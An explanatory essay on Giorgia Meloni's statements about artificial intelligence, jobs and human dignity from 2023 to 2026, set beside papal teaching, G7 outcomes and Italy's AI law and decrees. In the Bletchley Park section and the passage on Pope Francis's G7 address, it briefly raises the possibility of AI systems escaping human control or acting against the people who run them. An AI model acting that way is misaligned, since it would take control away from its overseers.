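# Giorgia Meloni on artificial intelligence, jobs and the central place of the human being

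## The first warnings, 2023 to January 2024

Giorgia Meloni has been prime minister of Italy since October 2022 and is the first woman to hold the office. She leads Brothers of Italy (Fratelli d'Italia), a national-conservative party she co-founded in 2012, and governs in coalition with other right-wing parties. Since the spring of 2023 she has spoken often about artificial intelligence, usually arguing that earlier machines took over physical labour but left people at the centre, that AI may take over intellectual work, and that politicians have to set rules for it. She wants human-centred AI, meaning AI that people develop and use to serve people, without giving up their rights, dignity or power to decide.

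Her interest followed the release of ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, in November 2022. Within months, people with no technical training had seen it draft letters, summarise reports and write working code, and the public debate about automation, which had mostly concerned robots and vehicles, expanded to office work. By May 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced democracies, were calling for an urgent assessment of such tools, which had caused both delight and alarm, according to Manila Bulletin's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* (2023). Italy had gone further than most countries. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT that spring and access did not return until the end of April, according to Italy News Online's *Italy to host AI conference during G7 Presidency* (2023). Meloni began to speak about AI internationally about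 two weeks later.

### The replacement argument

She put the argument most completely in a short passage of her speech to the UN General Assembly on 20 September 2023, which the United Nations (2023) published in English. With some wording from her press conference of 4 January 2024, which the Italian government also translated, it runs like this:

1. Past progress replaced mainly physical work.
2. The people whom machines relieved of that work moved into intellectual and organisational work, so the economy still needed them.
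3. AI may replace the intellect as well, which exposes highly specialised jobs along with simple ones.
4. The labour market will then need fewer and fewer people, while power and wealth collect in a few hands.
5. States should therefore govern AI, and do it together, because decisions at national level would have little effect.

Meloni's claims about physical work and about where displaced workers went are historical, and anyone can check them against the record. Her claim that AI may replace the intellect is a forecast, and she words it as one, saying that the intellect "risks being replaced". She also forecasts a labour market with fewer people in it. That forecast assumes, though she doesn't say so in these speeches, that once machines can think, there is no other kind of work for people to move into. Someone who agrees with her about the technology could still expect new jobs in care,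 in skilled trades or in occupations that nobody has named yet.

The concentration of wealth is a separate issue because it depends on who owns the machines and what governments do about the proceeds. This is presumably why Meloni ends by demanding rules rather than a halt.

Her history is also open to the objection that machines were replacing mental work long before ChatGPT. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations by hand for observatories, insurers and armies. Electronic machines eliminated that job and much routine bookkeeping. Machines also took on some of the mental work of codebreaking at Bletchley Park, the English country house where Meloni spoke about AI in November 2023. Decode39's *Meloni talks AI with Hoffman, eyes Italian-led G-7 to promote governance* mentions in passing that ancestors of the modern computer helped to break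 the German Enigma cipher there in the Second World War.

The objection weakens Meloni's argument, though less than it first seems to. In January 2024 she said that progress had replaced "mainly" physical work, which leaves room for the clerks. The older machines also took over only procedures that somebody could write down in full beforehand, and a person still decided which sums were worth doing. A language model can draft a contract or weigh two arguments without anyone having spelled out the steps, so the contrast she is after is probably much more between routine and open-ended work than between physical and mental work. That version fits the history better. It is also less frightening, because it recognises that employers still wanted people after an earlier, large wave of mental automation.

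### Democracy first, then jobs: May to July 2023

Meloni did not mention the labour market when she first made the argument, in a speech on 16 May 2023 to a Council of Europe summit in Reykjavik. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. She mentioned AI in the same sentence as genetic engineering and bioethics. According to the translation in the Italian Government's *President Meloni’s speech at the fourth Council of Europe Summit* (2023), she feared progress that replaces human capabilities where it used to expand them, "in a world increasingly dominated by inequality". An unequal world, she said, is not a democratic world and so not a European one. She had not yet distinguished between physical and intellectual work.

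Four days later she repeated the point at the G7 summit in Hiroshima. The Italian Government's *President Meloni's press conference at the G7 Summit* (2023) records her warning again that replacing human capabilities could increase inequality and so weaken democracies. She added that progress "is moving quicker than we are", a point she has made ever since.

Meloni brought the labour market into her warnings about AI during a visit to Washington in July 2023. She met President Joe Biden on the 27th, and the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni of Italy* (2023) has a single clause on AI, a promise of "intensified focus" on its impact, including during Italy's G7 presidency in 2024. The next day she spent two hours with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, according to the Italian Government's *President Meloni meets with Henry Kissinger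 in Washington* (2023). Digital Watch's undated report of her message in Washington, *Human-centred AI development*, describes the same trip, so it dates from the end of July 2023, about ten weeks after Reykjavik.

She gave the substance of that message in an interview recorded there for the Italian channel SkyTG24, which Decode39's *Meloni calls for global AI governance ahead of Rome-led G-7* summarised in English. Asked about AI, she put the possible effect of "thinking machines" on employment ahead of the technology's opportunities. She said she had discussed the subject at length with Elon Musk and that "he has not helped to reassure me". She also compared AI with globalisation, warning that if governments again let things go and tried to catch up later, the impact "could be irrecoverable".

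Much of Meloni's thinking about AI rests on her comparison with globalisation. In her opening remarks at her Washington press conference on 27 July, she did not mention AI but explained what she believes went wrong with globalisation. In the Italian Government's *President Meloni’s press conference in Washington* (2023), she says that the West expected free trade without rules to distribute wealth and spread democracy, but wealth became "verticalised", less democratic countries gained ground, and Western ones lost control of strategic goods. Applied to AI, this account gives her a reason to expect the gains to collect at the top, which the contrast between physical work and intellect does not give on its own. The analogy is limited, because governments had negotiated the trade rules themselves and could in principle renegotiate them, whereas in 2023 there were few rules for AI.

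Sometime between that trip and the autumn, she also received Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, in Rome. The official note, quoted by Decode39, lists work, democracy and ethics as the topics and adds that human identity, including "spiritual identity", must stay at the centre of everything.

### The United Nations and the "technological tsunami"

At the UN in September, Meloni repeated two points from Reykjavik, that AI must not be a "free zone without rules" and that it could concentrate wealth and power in the hands of a few. For the first time, she divided history into a physical and an intellectual phase. She also spoke more bluntly about employment than before, warning that the consequences could be "devastating" and that "more and more people will no longer be necessary". As remedies she named global governance mechanisms and algorethics, the idea, associated with the friar Paolo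 Benanti, that ethical principles should be built into algorithms.

These remarks took up fewer than 250 words near the end of a speech mostly about Ukraine, Africa and migrant trafficking. Meloni complained more widely that the world no longer puts the human being at the centre, and gave AI as one example alongside invasion, poverty and a reviving slave trade. She closed by quoting Pope John Paul II's view that politics comes from the human being and exists for the human being. Technology was a common topic in that year's general debate, where Digital Watch (2023) counted 94 speakers who touched on digital themes, twice the number in 2017.

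Two weeks later, on 5 October, she opened ComoLake, a conference on digital innovation at Cernobbio on Lake Como, with a video message. She spoke of "a real technological tsunami" that Italy must learn to face so as not to be swept away. Espansione Tv's *La Cernobbio del digitale* (2023) has the full Italian text. She applied the phrase to connected devices, self-learning algorithms and the virtual worlds of the metaverse as well as AI, and only afterwards discussed AI as a challenge of its own. She then repeated the replacement argument from New York almost word for word, with two changes. She now called the consequences for work "unpredictable" rather than devastating, and she added that in the age of physical automation "man remained at the centre", so the argument now also concerned the standing of human beings.

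Unlike the UN speech, the ComoLake message also covers practical measures. Meloni said her government was building a digital wallet, electronic health records, a cloud for the public administration, and broadband for rural areas and islands. She complained that too few people had the skills the digital era requires. Within a few minutes she worried about both a shortage of qualified workers and a future with no need for them. Both can be true, one now and the other later, but a government that trains people for digital jobs assumes that they will still be needed for some time.

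### Bletchley Park, 2 November 2023

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety, a field that aims to prevent serious harm from AI, including from systems that escape human control. Meloni was the only prime minister from an EU country to attend, according to Decode39's *Meloni vows to address AI ethics as Italy takes G-7 lead*.

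Il Globo's *Commitment to overcome Middle East crisis* quotes Meloni on AI, beginning with work. She announced an international conference on AI and labour for Italy's G7 year, to find ways to ensure that AI "helps and does not replace those who work". She repeated that without rules the labour market might have no use for more and more people, with serious consequences for the distribution of wealth. She then listed other dangers in one sentence: opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private life, and crime, since language models could help people make weapons, cause biological harm, mount cyberattacks or write more convincing phishing messages.

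That sentence was new, and it suited the occasion. Every criminal danger in it involves a person misusing a tool. In the passages Il Globo quotes, Meloni does not mention that a system might act against the intentions of the people who run it, a possibility that worried many others at the summit.

She also began calling AI "the greatest intellectual, practical and anthropological challenge of this age", the phrase she has used most since. By "anthropological" she means that AI raises the question of what human beings are and what they are for, beyond any economic or technical question.

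Her host, Sunak, sounded more optimistic about jobs. He said that AI should be like a copilot, credited it with creating 50,000 jobs and talked about developing skills, according to Messaggero Veneto's *Sunak, l'intelligenza artificiale deve essere come un copilota* (2023). Both leaders wanted AI to assist workers, but Sunak described it as already doing so, while Meloni said this would not happen without rules. The Conferenza delle Regioni e delle Province autonome (2023), which represents Italy's regional governments, quotes her, apparently from the same summit, as wanting a legal framework in which innovation and regulation go forward together.

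### Ministers and journalists: November 2023 to January 2024

Meloni gave the broadest of these early speeches one week after Bletchley, to a meeting of ministers in Rome. The Italian Government's *Meeting of the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transition* (2023) dates the meeting to 9 November and lists the many ministers who attended at Palazzo Chigi, the prime minister's office. Decode39 reported what she told them.

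Meloni's main new point was about rivalry between states. She said that AI, like energy, gives an advantage to whoever controls it, and that a race between leaders and laggards "can give rise to tensions, if not outright conflict". She also described the threat to democracy more concretely than she had in Reykjavik in May, when she had spoken of inequality. She now warned of foreign interference in a world where people would struggle to tell real content from fabricated content.

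Even with this audience, Meloni said more about jobs than about anything else. She said outright that the danger reached "highly skilled workers". She also returned to globalisation and its "verticalisation of wealth", this time adding that the middle class had lost out. The middle class may be her real concern. The automation of physical work had pushed people towards desk jobs, and the middle class had made its living from those jobs. She told the ministers that rules did not mean working against companies, whose interests she called legitimate though sometimes at odds with those of the public.

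By the new year, Meloni had almost stopped mentioning the other dangers. On 4 January 2024 she held her end-of-year press conference, which illness had twice postponed, and ended her introduction with AI because the head of the journalists' professional body had just raised it. In the Italian Government's *President Meloni’s press conference* (2024), she says she is concerned about AI "at various levels", but then discusses only the labour market and the slowness of politics. She repeats the replacement argument and warns of "a labour market in which fewer and fewer people are needed". She also names a particular occupation for the first time in these speeches, telling the reporters that journalism is among the professions at risk without fully realising it.

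She also admitted to a doubt, saying "I can't tell you whether we are still in time". She had complained since May that technology moves faster than governments, but this went further. She holds that only global decisions can be effective, yet she also said that multilateral decisions take especially long. If both are true, the remedy she recommends is the one most likely to arrive late. Her answer that morning was to start early. She said she was already working on a separate initiative on how AI would affect work, to be held before the G7 leaders met in June.

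## The G7 presidency and Catholic social teaching

Italy held the G7 presidency throughout 2024, so Meloni had a large say in the agenda. She made AI one of the main subjects and invited Pope Francis to speak to the other leaders about it. By then she had been making the replacement argument for months, often in words that sound Catholic. The wording alone doesn't show how much of the argument she owes to the Church, but the dates help to settle that.

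### From the "Italian way" to the invitation

On 12 March 2024, Meloni sent a video message to a government conference on AI in Italy. Meloni (2024), in *President Meloni's video message to the event 'L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia'*, called AI the main challenge ahead "from an anthropological point of view" before mentioning economics and productivity. She repeated the replacement argument in slightly sharper form, calling the intellect "the very thing that has always prevented people from being replaced by machines". This comes close to stating an assumption she left unspoken in 2023, that people have nothing but their intellect to fall back on.

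The rest of the message dealt with practical plans for an "Italian way" of developing and governing AI, with a national law, a supervisory authority and EUR 1 billion of investment. CDP Venture Capital, an arm of the state-controlled lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, would invest the money through a new fund and several existing ones, and Meloni hoped private investors would follow. The plans make sense as industrial policy, but they would do little about a worldwide fall in the demand for workers. Meloni herself had said in January that only global decisions could be effective. If the investment succeeds, it will also speed up the development of the technology she worries about.

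Six weeks later, on 26 April, she announced that Francis would join the summit's session on AI, the first time a pope had taken part in the G7. In her statement, published in full in the Italian Government's *G7* (2024), she said she wanted AI to be "both human-centred and human-controlled" and promised to bring the Holy See's work on AI ethics to the other leaders. The statement is her most openly Catholic text on AI, and it does not mention jobs.

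She was referring to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short statement of principles such as transparency, inclusion and impartiality. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched it in February 2020. Microsoft, IBM and Giuseppe Conte's Italian government joined at once, according to Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2024). The network company Cisco signed on 23 April 2024, three days before Meloni's announcement, according to *Pope Francis at the G7 in Puglia* (2024), published on the partisan site The Conservative. Signing is voluntary, and no authority checks whether signatories keep to the principles. The Call's central idea is algorethics.

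Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan friar behind that idea, worked for both the Vatican and the Italian government. He taught at the Pontifical Gregorian University and sat on the UN's expert group on AI. In January 2024 he became chair of a commission on AI and journalism at Meloni's office, succeeding the former prime minister Giuliano Amato. Instituto Humanitas Unisinos quotes him as saying that Italy and the Holy See are close in their intentions as well as geographically. Meloni had already used the word "algorethics" at the UN in September 2023, so his appointment was probably more a result of her interest than its cause.

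In May she addressed the AI summit in Seoul, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit, again by video. The Italian text, published by Agenzia Vista (2024), contains some of her bleakest remarks on work. She said that more and more workers "could become useless" and that the middle class, "the backbone of our societies", could disappear. She asked companies to focus on risk management and transparency. She concluded that AI should be on a human scale and under human control, with the human being as its purpose.

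### Francis at Borgo Egnazia

The leaders met in June at Borgo Egnazia, a resort in Puglia. The session on the 14th covered AI, energy, Africa and the Mediterranean, and included leaders of countries outside the G7, among them India, Brazil and Kenya. In *President Meloni's opening address at the working session 'Artificial Intelligence, Energy, Africa-Mediterranean'*, Meloni (2024) said little about AI beyond its opportunities and hidden risks, and gave Francis the floor.

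The Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) contains the full address. Francis called AI "an exciting and fearsome tool". He said the good or harm in a tool depends on its use, since people sharpened flints both to cut hides and to kill one another. He added that AI only partly fits this account, because a knife stays under the control of whoever holds it, while an AI system can adapt to its task and make choices independently of the person.

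Francis then distinguished a machine's choices, made by fixed criteria or statistical inference, from human decisions, which in his view involve wisdom and a practical judgement about consequences for other people. His example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It predicts the risk of another crime from data such as ethnic origin and credit rating, so it may build in old prejudices, and it can't account for a prisoner changing. He said people must therefore keep "proper human control" over the choices of AI programs, because "human dignity itself depends on it".

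Pope Francis was firmest about war, urging states to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and eventually to ban them. He also said that neither users nor programmers will fully control advanced AI, especially once programs communicate with each other to improve their performance. Meloni had not gone that far at Bletchley Park, where she spoke about criminals misusing AI.

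Francis also said in the address that generative AI only rearranges what it finds and "does not develop new analyses or concepts". This was doubtful in 2024 and is wrong now. Meloni would have had much less reason to worry about the intellect if it had been true.

Francis said very little about employment. He listed "giving demanding and arduous work to machines" among the possible benefits of AI, and he worried about injustice between rich and poor nations and between social classes. He did not predict that workers would become unnecessary, so his speech did not back the replacement argument. But he agreed with Meloni that governments have to act. He ended by insisting that "Politics is necessary!" and that politicians must create the conditions for AI to be used well. Orlandi (2024), reporting for Euronews, took his main message to be that leaders should put human dignity first. According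 to ANSA (2024), Meloni told him afterwards that his words were "clearly an inspiration for each of us".

Francis's speech also drew Catholic criticism. The day after the session, Fontana (2024), in *Il papa al G7, un'occasione persa* ("The Pope at the G7, a missed opportunity"), complained that Francis had spent too long on technical detail and proposed only that everyone look for agreement on some principles. He wrote that this was good for a politician but too little for a pope. He asked what human dignity rests on, if not on God and natural law, the moral order that Catholics believe reason can discover in human nature. Without such a foundation, he thought, ethical consensus is only a convergence of opinions or interests.

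His complaint about God is not quite fair, because the published text mentions God several times, though Fontana noted that Francis delivered a shorter version. He is right that the speech leaves out natural law, but the omission looks deliberate. Francis said that in a plural world it is hard to find a single hierarchy of values, but that people can still share principles for resolving particular conflicts. He was speaking to the leaders of India and Turkey as well as to Meloni. The objection would apply at least as much to her, because she speaks of the centrality of the human being without giving a basis for it.

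### What the G7 agreed

The G7 leaders discussed AI and jobs in their communiqué with less alarm than Meloni. They promised to work for AI that "enables increased productivity, quality jobs, and decent work", and asked their labour ministers for an action plan on AI at work, with retraining and attention to workers' rights. They acknowledged "potential challenges and risks to our labor markets", but did not mention people becoming unnecessary or the middle class disappearing. They came closest to addressing concentrated wealth when they encouraged competition authorities to monitor the AI industry. They also promised a "brand", in effect a label, for organisations that voluntarily report on how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.

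The G7 leaders did not adopt Francis's proposed ban on autonomous weapons, and asked only for military AI that is responsible and complies with international law. They were closer to him on courts, writing that AI must not interfere with "the decision-making power of judges". Officials normally negotiate most of a summit statement in advance, so the match with his example is probably a coincidence.

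The G7 labour ministers (2024) agreed the action plan in September. They promised reskilling for all workers, "including those displaced by AI". This acknowledged more openly than the leaders had that AI would put some people out of work. In a joint statement, L7 and B7, which represent trade unions and employers at the G7, welcomed the plan as the first international initiative of its kind with a strong focus on labour. They also asked governments for concrete action and regular follow-up, with reports from the International Labour Organization and the OECD. The request was fair, since such a plan does not bind governments.

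Outside assessments are limited. In *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future*, written for the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, Davies (2024) credited Italy for its strategy, investment and attention to the labour market. She described Meloni's approach as cautious and recommended that the G7 set up an AI safety and security board. She published less than three weeks after the summit, too early to judge results, and her account of AI safety is unreliable. For example, she wrote that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for a six-month pause, when he had dismissed it as inadequate.

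The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) graded members on the communiqué's promise that AI would foster "inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". Canada received full marks and France partial marks. The grades measure whether a government took steps in the promised direction, not whether those steps helped workers.

Once she was speaking for Italy alone, Meloni returned to a darker view of AI. In *UNGA79*, her speech to the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2024, she warned of "dramatic" consequences for the labour market, "with wealth becoming even more verticalised and concentrated". During the same trip she met Elon Musk and the heads of Google and OpenAI to discuss AI governance and investment in Italy, according to the Italian Government's *UNGA* (2024). She was seeking investment from some of the people she feared would accumulate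 that wealth, though there is nothing improper in that.

### Her speeches beside the doctrine

Catholic social teaching, the body of church doctrine on work, property and society, begins with *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) that Leo XIII issued on 15 May 1891. Leo rejected socialism and defended private property. He also held that a wage must be enough to live on regardless of the market rate, that workers may form associations, and that the state has a duty to protect them. He wrote that a small number of very rich men had laid on the labouring poor a yoke little better than slavery. Meloni's warnings about wealth in a few hands resemble Leo's, but she bases hers on globalisation and doesn't cite him in her 2024 speeches on AI. Critics of inequality who have no religion give the same warnings.

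John Paul II issued the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* in 1981 to mark the ninetieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. His main principle is that work is "for man" and not man "for work", by which he meant that work has dignity because a person does it, whatever the product is worth. He derived from this the priority of labour over capital. Machines and factories are products of earlier labour, so they are instruments, and the claims of workers come before those of the owners. Meloni uses the same vocabulary when she asks for AI that has the human being as its end, but she leaves out his point about capital.

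John Paul also wrote about machines, and came closer to the replacement argument than any other pope before the age of AI. He said technology is normally the worker's ally but can become almost an enemy when mechanisation "supplants" him, takes away his satisfaction and responsibility, or puts him out of work. He was describing something that had already happened, which puts him at odds with Meloni's history, in which people remained at the centre as long as machines replaced only physical work. Leo XIII wrote *Rerum Novarum* because he thought industry had pushed workers out of the centre. The Catholic account therefore treats AI as worsening an old wrong, while Meloni treats the danger as new.

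Meloni named her source in only a few places. The sentence she quoted in April 2024, that political activity "comes from man, is exercised by man and is for man", is from John Paul II's address to the UN on 2 October 1979. He was speaking about peace and human rights, not machines, and went on to say that politics loses much of its reason to exist when it becomes an end in itself. Meloni had already closed her September 2023 UN speech with the same thought. She also drew explicitly on the Rome Call and algorethics, but none of these borrowings concerns employment.

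The dates also suggest that Meloni's replacement argument did not come from the Pope. She had set it out in full by September 2023, nine months before Francis spoke at the G7, and she repeated it in March 2024, before she announced his visit. Francis warned that AI could take jobs and enrich a few at the expense of many in his message for the World Day of Peace, but he issued it only in December 2023. Even some of the shared vocabulary appeared in her speeches first. Decode39 reported that she told the UN in September 2023 that leaders must "put man, with his rights, back at the centre", and Francis later gave part of his G7 address a very similar heading. Neither necessarily copied the other, since the phrase is common in Catholic and conservative politics. Older Catholic doctrine may well have shaped her thinking, but as far as her speeches show, she took a secular argument about jobs and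 put it in Catholic terms.

Two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence, in January 2025. It came too late to be a source for Meloni's 2024 speeches, but it helps explain an apparent inconsistency in one of them. At the UN in September, she doubted whether AI deserved its name, because "intelligence is about asking questions, not answering them through data processing". If AI isn't intelligent, it is odd to fear that it will replace the intellect. *Antiqua et Nova* distinguishes the ability to perform tasks, which machines have, from human intelligence, which belongs to a whole person with a body, relationships and a desire for truth. On this view, a machine could take over tasks that people are paid to do without becoming anything like a person.

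But the same distinction creates a difficulty for Meloni. If a person's worth never lay in those tasks, no worker can become "useless" in the sense that matters most to the Church. Meloni presumably means useless to employers, but she often speaks as if people's place in the labour market decided their standing as human beings, and the officials warn against valuing people by the work they can do.

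Meloni and the popes also want different measures. Leo XIII and John Paul II made demands about wages and unions, and John Paul was open to workers sharing in the ownership and profits of firms. Francis wanted to outlaw a class of weapons. Meloni asked for global governance, responsible companies and Italian investment. She expected wealth to concentrate, but in these speeches she proposed no way of sharing it. She sympathizes mainly with the middle class, while the popes are more concerned with the poor and poor countries. She is, however, more specific than Francis was at the G7 about how AI could harm people who now have good jobs.

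### Leo XIV and Magnifica Humanitas

Francis died in April 2025, and his successor linked Catholic teaching on work much more closely to AI. The American Robert Prevost took the name Leo XIV, mainly in memory of Leo XIII. Gatto (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas (MH)*, quotes him telling the cardinals that *Rerum Novarum* answered the first great industrial revolution and that the Church must now respond to another one and to AI, with its challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". Decode39's *Meloni pledges ethical AI alliance with Pope Leo XIV* reports that in a phone call soon after his election, Meloni promised to keep working with the Holy See on human-centred AI, and that she referred to his words to the cardinals in her statement.

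Meloni was present on 21 June 2025 when Pope Leo spoke to politicians from 68 countries at a Vatican event for the Jubilee, the Catholic holy year. According to the Reuters account, published by Malay Mail as *Pope Leo warns politicians of the challenges posed by AI*, Leo said AI should be used to serve the good of human beings, "not to diminish them or even to replace them". This is closer to Meloni's wording than anything in Francis's G7 address, although Leo was talking mainly about young people and the difference between a machine's "static memory" and a person's creative memory.

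Pope Leo XIV dated his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. The Saveriani, a Catholic missionary order, call the parallel explicit and intentional in an essay also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*. They say Leo XIII defended the dignity of work in the age of the factory, and Leo XIV is defending the dignity of the person in the age of the algorithm. In the 82-page encyclical, Leo XIV warns that AI could deepen inequality and concentrate power, and demands that governments and technology leaders "disarm" it, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Fontana, who had been very critical of Francis two years earlier, welcomed the encyclical in *Magnifica humanitas rompe il silenzio sulla dottrina sociale* as a return to formal social doctrine after what he considered a pause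 under Francis.

In Italy the opposition was the first to respond to Pope Leo's encyclical. Elly Schlein, leader of the centre-left Democratic Party, praised his warning about technological power "in a few hands", a phrase consistent with Meloni's own language since 2023. Schlein's colleagues cited the encyclical in support of stricter regulation of platforms and algorithms. Decode39's *How Italy's Democratic Party is using Pope Leo's AI encyclical* reports no comment from Meloni on the text. It mentions only that her government had earlier backed the Vatican against attacks by Donald Trump, and that both camps want Catholic votes in the general election expected in 2027. A full endorsement might have been awkward for her, because Leo also criticises power politics and the weakening of international institutions, and the left had already used his letter to argue for tougher rules than hers.

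A few days before the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, the presidents of the member countries' bishops' conferences took the encyclical to the leaders directly. They asked governments and technology companies for clear international rules that place technology at the service of the person. Santucci (2026), in *L'IA arriva al G7*, reports the appeal, whose signatories include Cardinal Matteo Zuppi, head of the Italian conference. Meloni has asked for international rules since her first speeches on AI, but the bishops wrote that regulating AI "is not enough". They want states to take it out of an arms race that is now economic and cognitive as well as military. They also criticised G7 governments for cutting development aid.

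## Jobs, wealth and Italian law, 2025 and 2026

Italy already had an AI law when the bishops wrote to the G7. Parliament passed it in September 2025 to complement the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier systems. On 10 June 2026 Meloni's cabinet gave preliminary approval to two decrees to implement the Italian law. In its communiqué, the cabinet claimed that its approach was in "objective harmony" with *Magnifica Humanitas*, which was less than a month old (Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026).

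The decrees follow the rule that AI may assist people but not replace them. Meloni states the same rule in her speeches, but she is talking about whether people will still have work, while the decrees mostly deal with who makes decisions.

### Warnings for unions, opportunities for business

In late February 2026, Meloni sent a written message to a conference on AI and work. She repeated her Seoul warning about workers becoming useless. But according to Decode39's *PM Meloni*, she now expected ungoverned AI to make the middle class steadily poorer rather than make it disappear, a more modest prediction that is easier to check.

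As 9colonne summarised her remedies, the government would work with leading technology companies to retrain young people and adults. It wanted firms to use AI to make work safer and less repetitive, and it promised rules to make algorithms transparent and protect personal data and copyright.

LaPresse's *Meloni* (2026) quotes her as telling labour consultants at their annual Festival of Work on 23 May that Italy had 1.2 million more permanent employees and 550,000 fewer precarious workers, with unemployment at its lowest level ever recorded. On 2 July she spoke in Padua to the congress of UIL, one of Italy's three main union confederations. Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency dispatch, quotes her as saying there that the risk that the labour market would expel millions of people, while wealth became ever more concentrated, was "unfortunately very real". The two speeches are compatible, since the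 first describes the present and the second a possible future, but she did not connect them herself.

"Millions" was more specific than her usual "more and more people". She also asked how to ensure that wealth "continues to be distributed", and called work a matter of dignity and identity as well as income, much as the popes do. She still did not suggest a way to distribute the wealth, such as a tax or shared ownership. She then discussed AI agents and who is to blame when they cause harm.

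By the autumn she sounded calmer, though her emphasis seems to depend a good deal on the audience. In a video message to the television programme *Forum* on 9 September, quoted by Radiocor, she described a choice between innovation that serves people and innovation that ends up conditioning them, and said her government had chosen the first. In October she told a business forum at Varignana that AI could be a great opportunity if governed properly, and that Italy was well placed to take it. Zazoom's *Meloni indica la via italiana all'Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) sums up her position as AI that serves people and firms without replacing them.

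### Law 132 of 2025

Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) begins by promoting correct, transparent and responsible use of AI "in an anthropocentric dimension", the legal version of Meloni's idea of human-centred AI. Articles 11 to 13 deal with work.

Under Article 11, AI in the workplace should improve working conditions, protect workers' health, and raise quality and productivity, without discrimination. These are principles, and a worker would struggle to sue over most of them. The article also obliges employers to tell workers about AI, but this adds little because it applies only in the cases that an earlier transparency decree already covered. According to Sistema Ratio, that decree requires an employer who uses fully automated systems for decisions or monitoring to tell workers, before the job starts, which aspects of the job the systems affect, how they work,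 and what data and main parameters they use.

Article 12 creates an observatory at the labour ministry to monitor the effects of AI on employment, identify the sectors most affected and draw up a strategy. Its role is advisory, and it has no power to stop employers from doing anything. The ministry had 90 days to set it up, until early January 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA*. At the end of February, the labour minister, Marina Calderone, was still about to appoint its members, according to Prima Pagina News' *Intelligenza Artificiale e Lavoro* (2026). Paolo Benanti, the friar behind algorethics, leads it. Delays of several weeks are normal in Italian administration, but Meloni has complained for years that politics moves too slowly for AI.

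### Dismissed by software

The June measures are much firmer. An employer may not hire, discipline or dismiss anyone, or change their contract, on the basis of automated processing alone. A person with real power to decide must make the final decision. Workers can ask for an intelligible explanation, and the employer must then tell them how far AI influenced the outcome and what the main parameters were.

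A dismissal that breaks the rule is void. In Italy, a worker whose dismissal is void can normally return to the job with back pay, while many dismissals that are unjustified but not void lead only to compensation. The ban is not new, because EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018, but the explanation and the automatic nullity go further than that law.

One gap in the rule is that a manager who approves whatever the software recommends has arguably taken a decision, and it may be hard to prove otherwise. The duty to explain helps a little, since a manager who can't give reasons will appear not to have made the decision. A wider gap is that the rule stops AI from dismissing people but lets employers dismiss them because AI can do their work. If a publisher concludes that software can do the work of ten translators, a human being can sign all ten dismissal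 letters. Italian law lets employers dismiss for genuine economic or organisational reasons, and the cabinet did not propose to change that. It wrote that the rule "does not hold back innovation in company processes".

Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 421* (2026) records that the government sent the draft to Parliament on 3 July. The government gave final approval on 4 August, and Legislative Decree 179 of 2026 came into force on 23 October. By then, unlawful use of AI could make sanctions against employees void, according to NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull'uso illegittimo dell'AI*. Employers also have to assess the risks of AI at work and train staff about them, according to Coinlabs' *Intelligenza artificiale al lavoro* (2026).

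The final text also contains an exception that has attracted the sharpest criticism. Cavalli (2026), in *Curriculum scartati dall'Intelligenza artificiale*, reports that in August the government added a clarification that searching for and selecting applications does not count as a final decision, even when it keeps a candidate out of the next stage. Software can therefore reject a CV that no one has read. Cavalli traced the wording to an amendment sent to parliamentary committees on 24 July by Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, a law firm that advises companies using AI to manage staff. The government's version, eleven days later, was the same except for two missing words. A coincidence is unlikely, though the similarity doesn't prove how the wording reached the government.

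Mistakes in screening are common. Cavalli cites a 2021 survey by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture of more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Of these, 88% admitted that their software rejected qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs, and 94% said so for middle-skilled ones. The newspaper *Il Fatto Quotidiano* also objected to letting an algorithm decide who gets a job, according to Zazoom's *Decreto Ai* (2026). A rejected applicant may still have a claim under the EU's data protection regulation, which overrides Italian law. The regulation gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example of an automated decision. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, including recruitment systems, to 2 December 2027.

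### A lawyer with an AI assistant

Article 13 of Law 132 covers the intellectual professions, the kind of work Meloni worries about most. It permits professionals to use AI for support as long as their own intellectual work prevails. A lawyer may therefore ask an AI system to draft an appeal in a contract dispute, but she must tell her client about the system in clear, simple and complete language. The Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio, the local bar association, stressed this duty in *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*.

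Article 13 gives no way of measuring whether a lawyer's own work prevails. If an AI system writes thirty pages in five minutes and she spends four hours checking precedents and rebuilding the main argument, she has done most of the work by time and probably by importance, but not by word count. A sensible court would presumably ask who exercised the legal judgement.

If a precedent cited by a lawyer turns out not to exist, she is responsible under the June measures. Article 13 has no penalty of its own, so her client would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the bar would have to rely on its disciplinary rules. The cabinet gave professional bodies six months to adapt their regulations and told them to teach members how AI systems work and what the law and professional ethics require.

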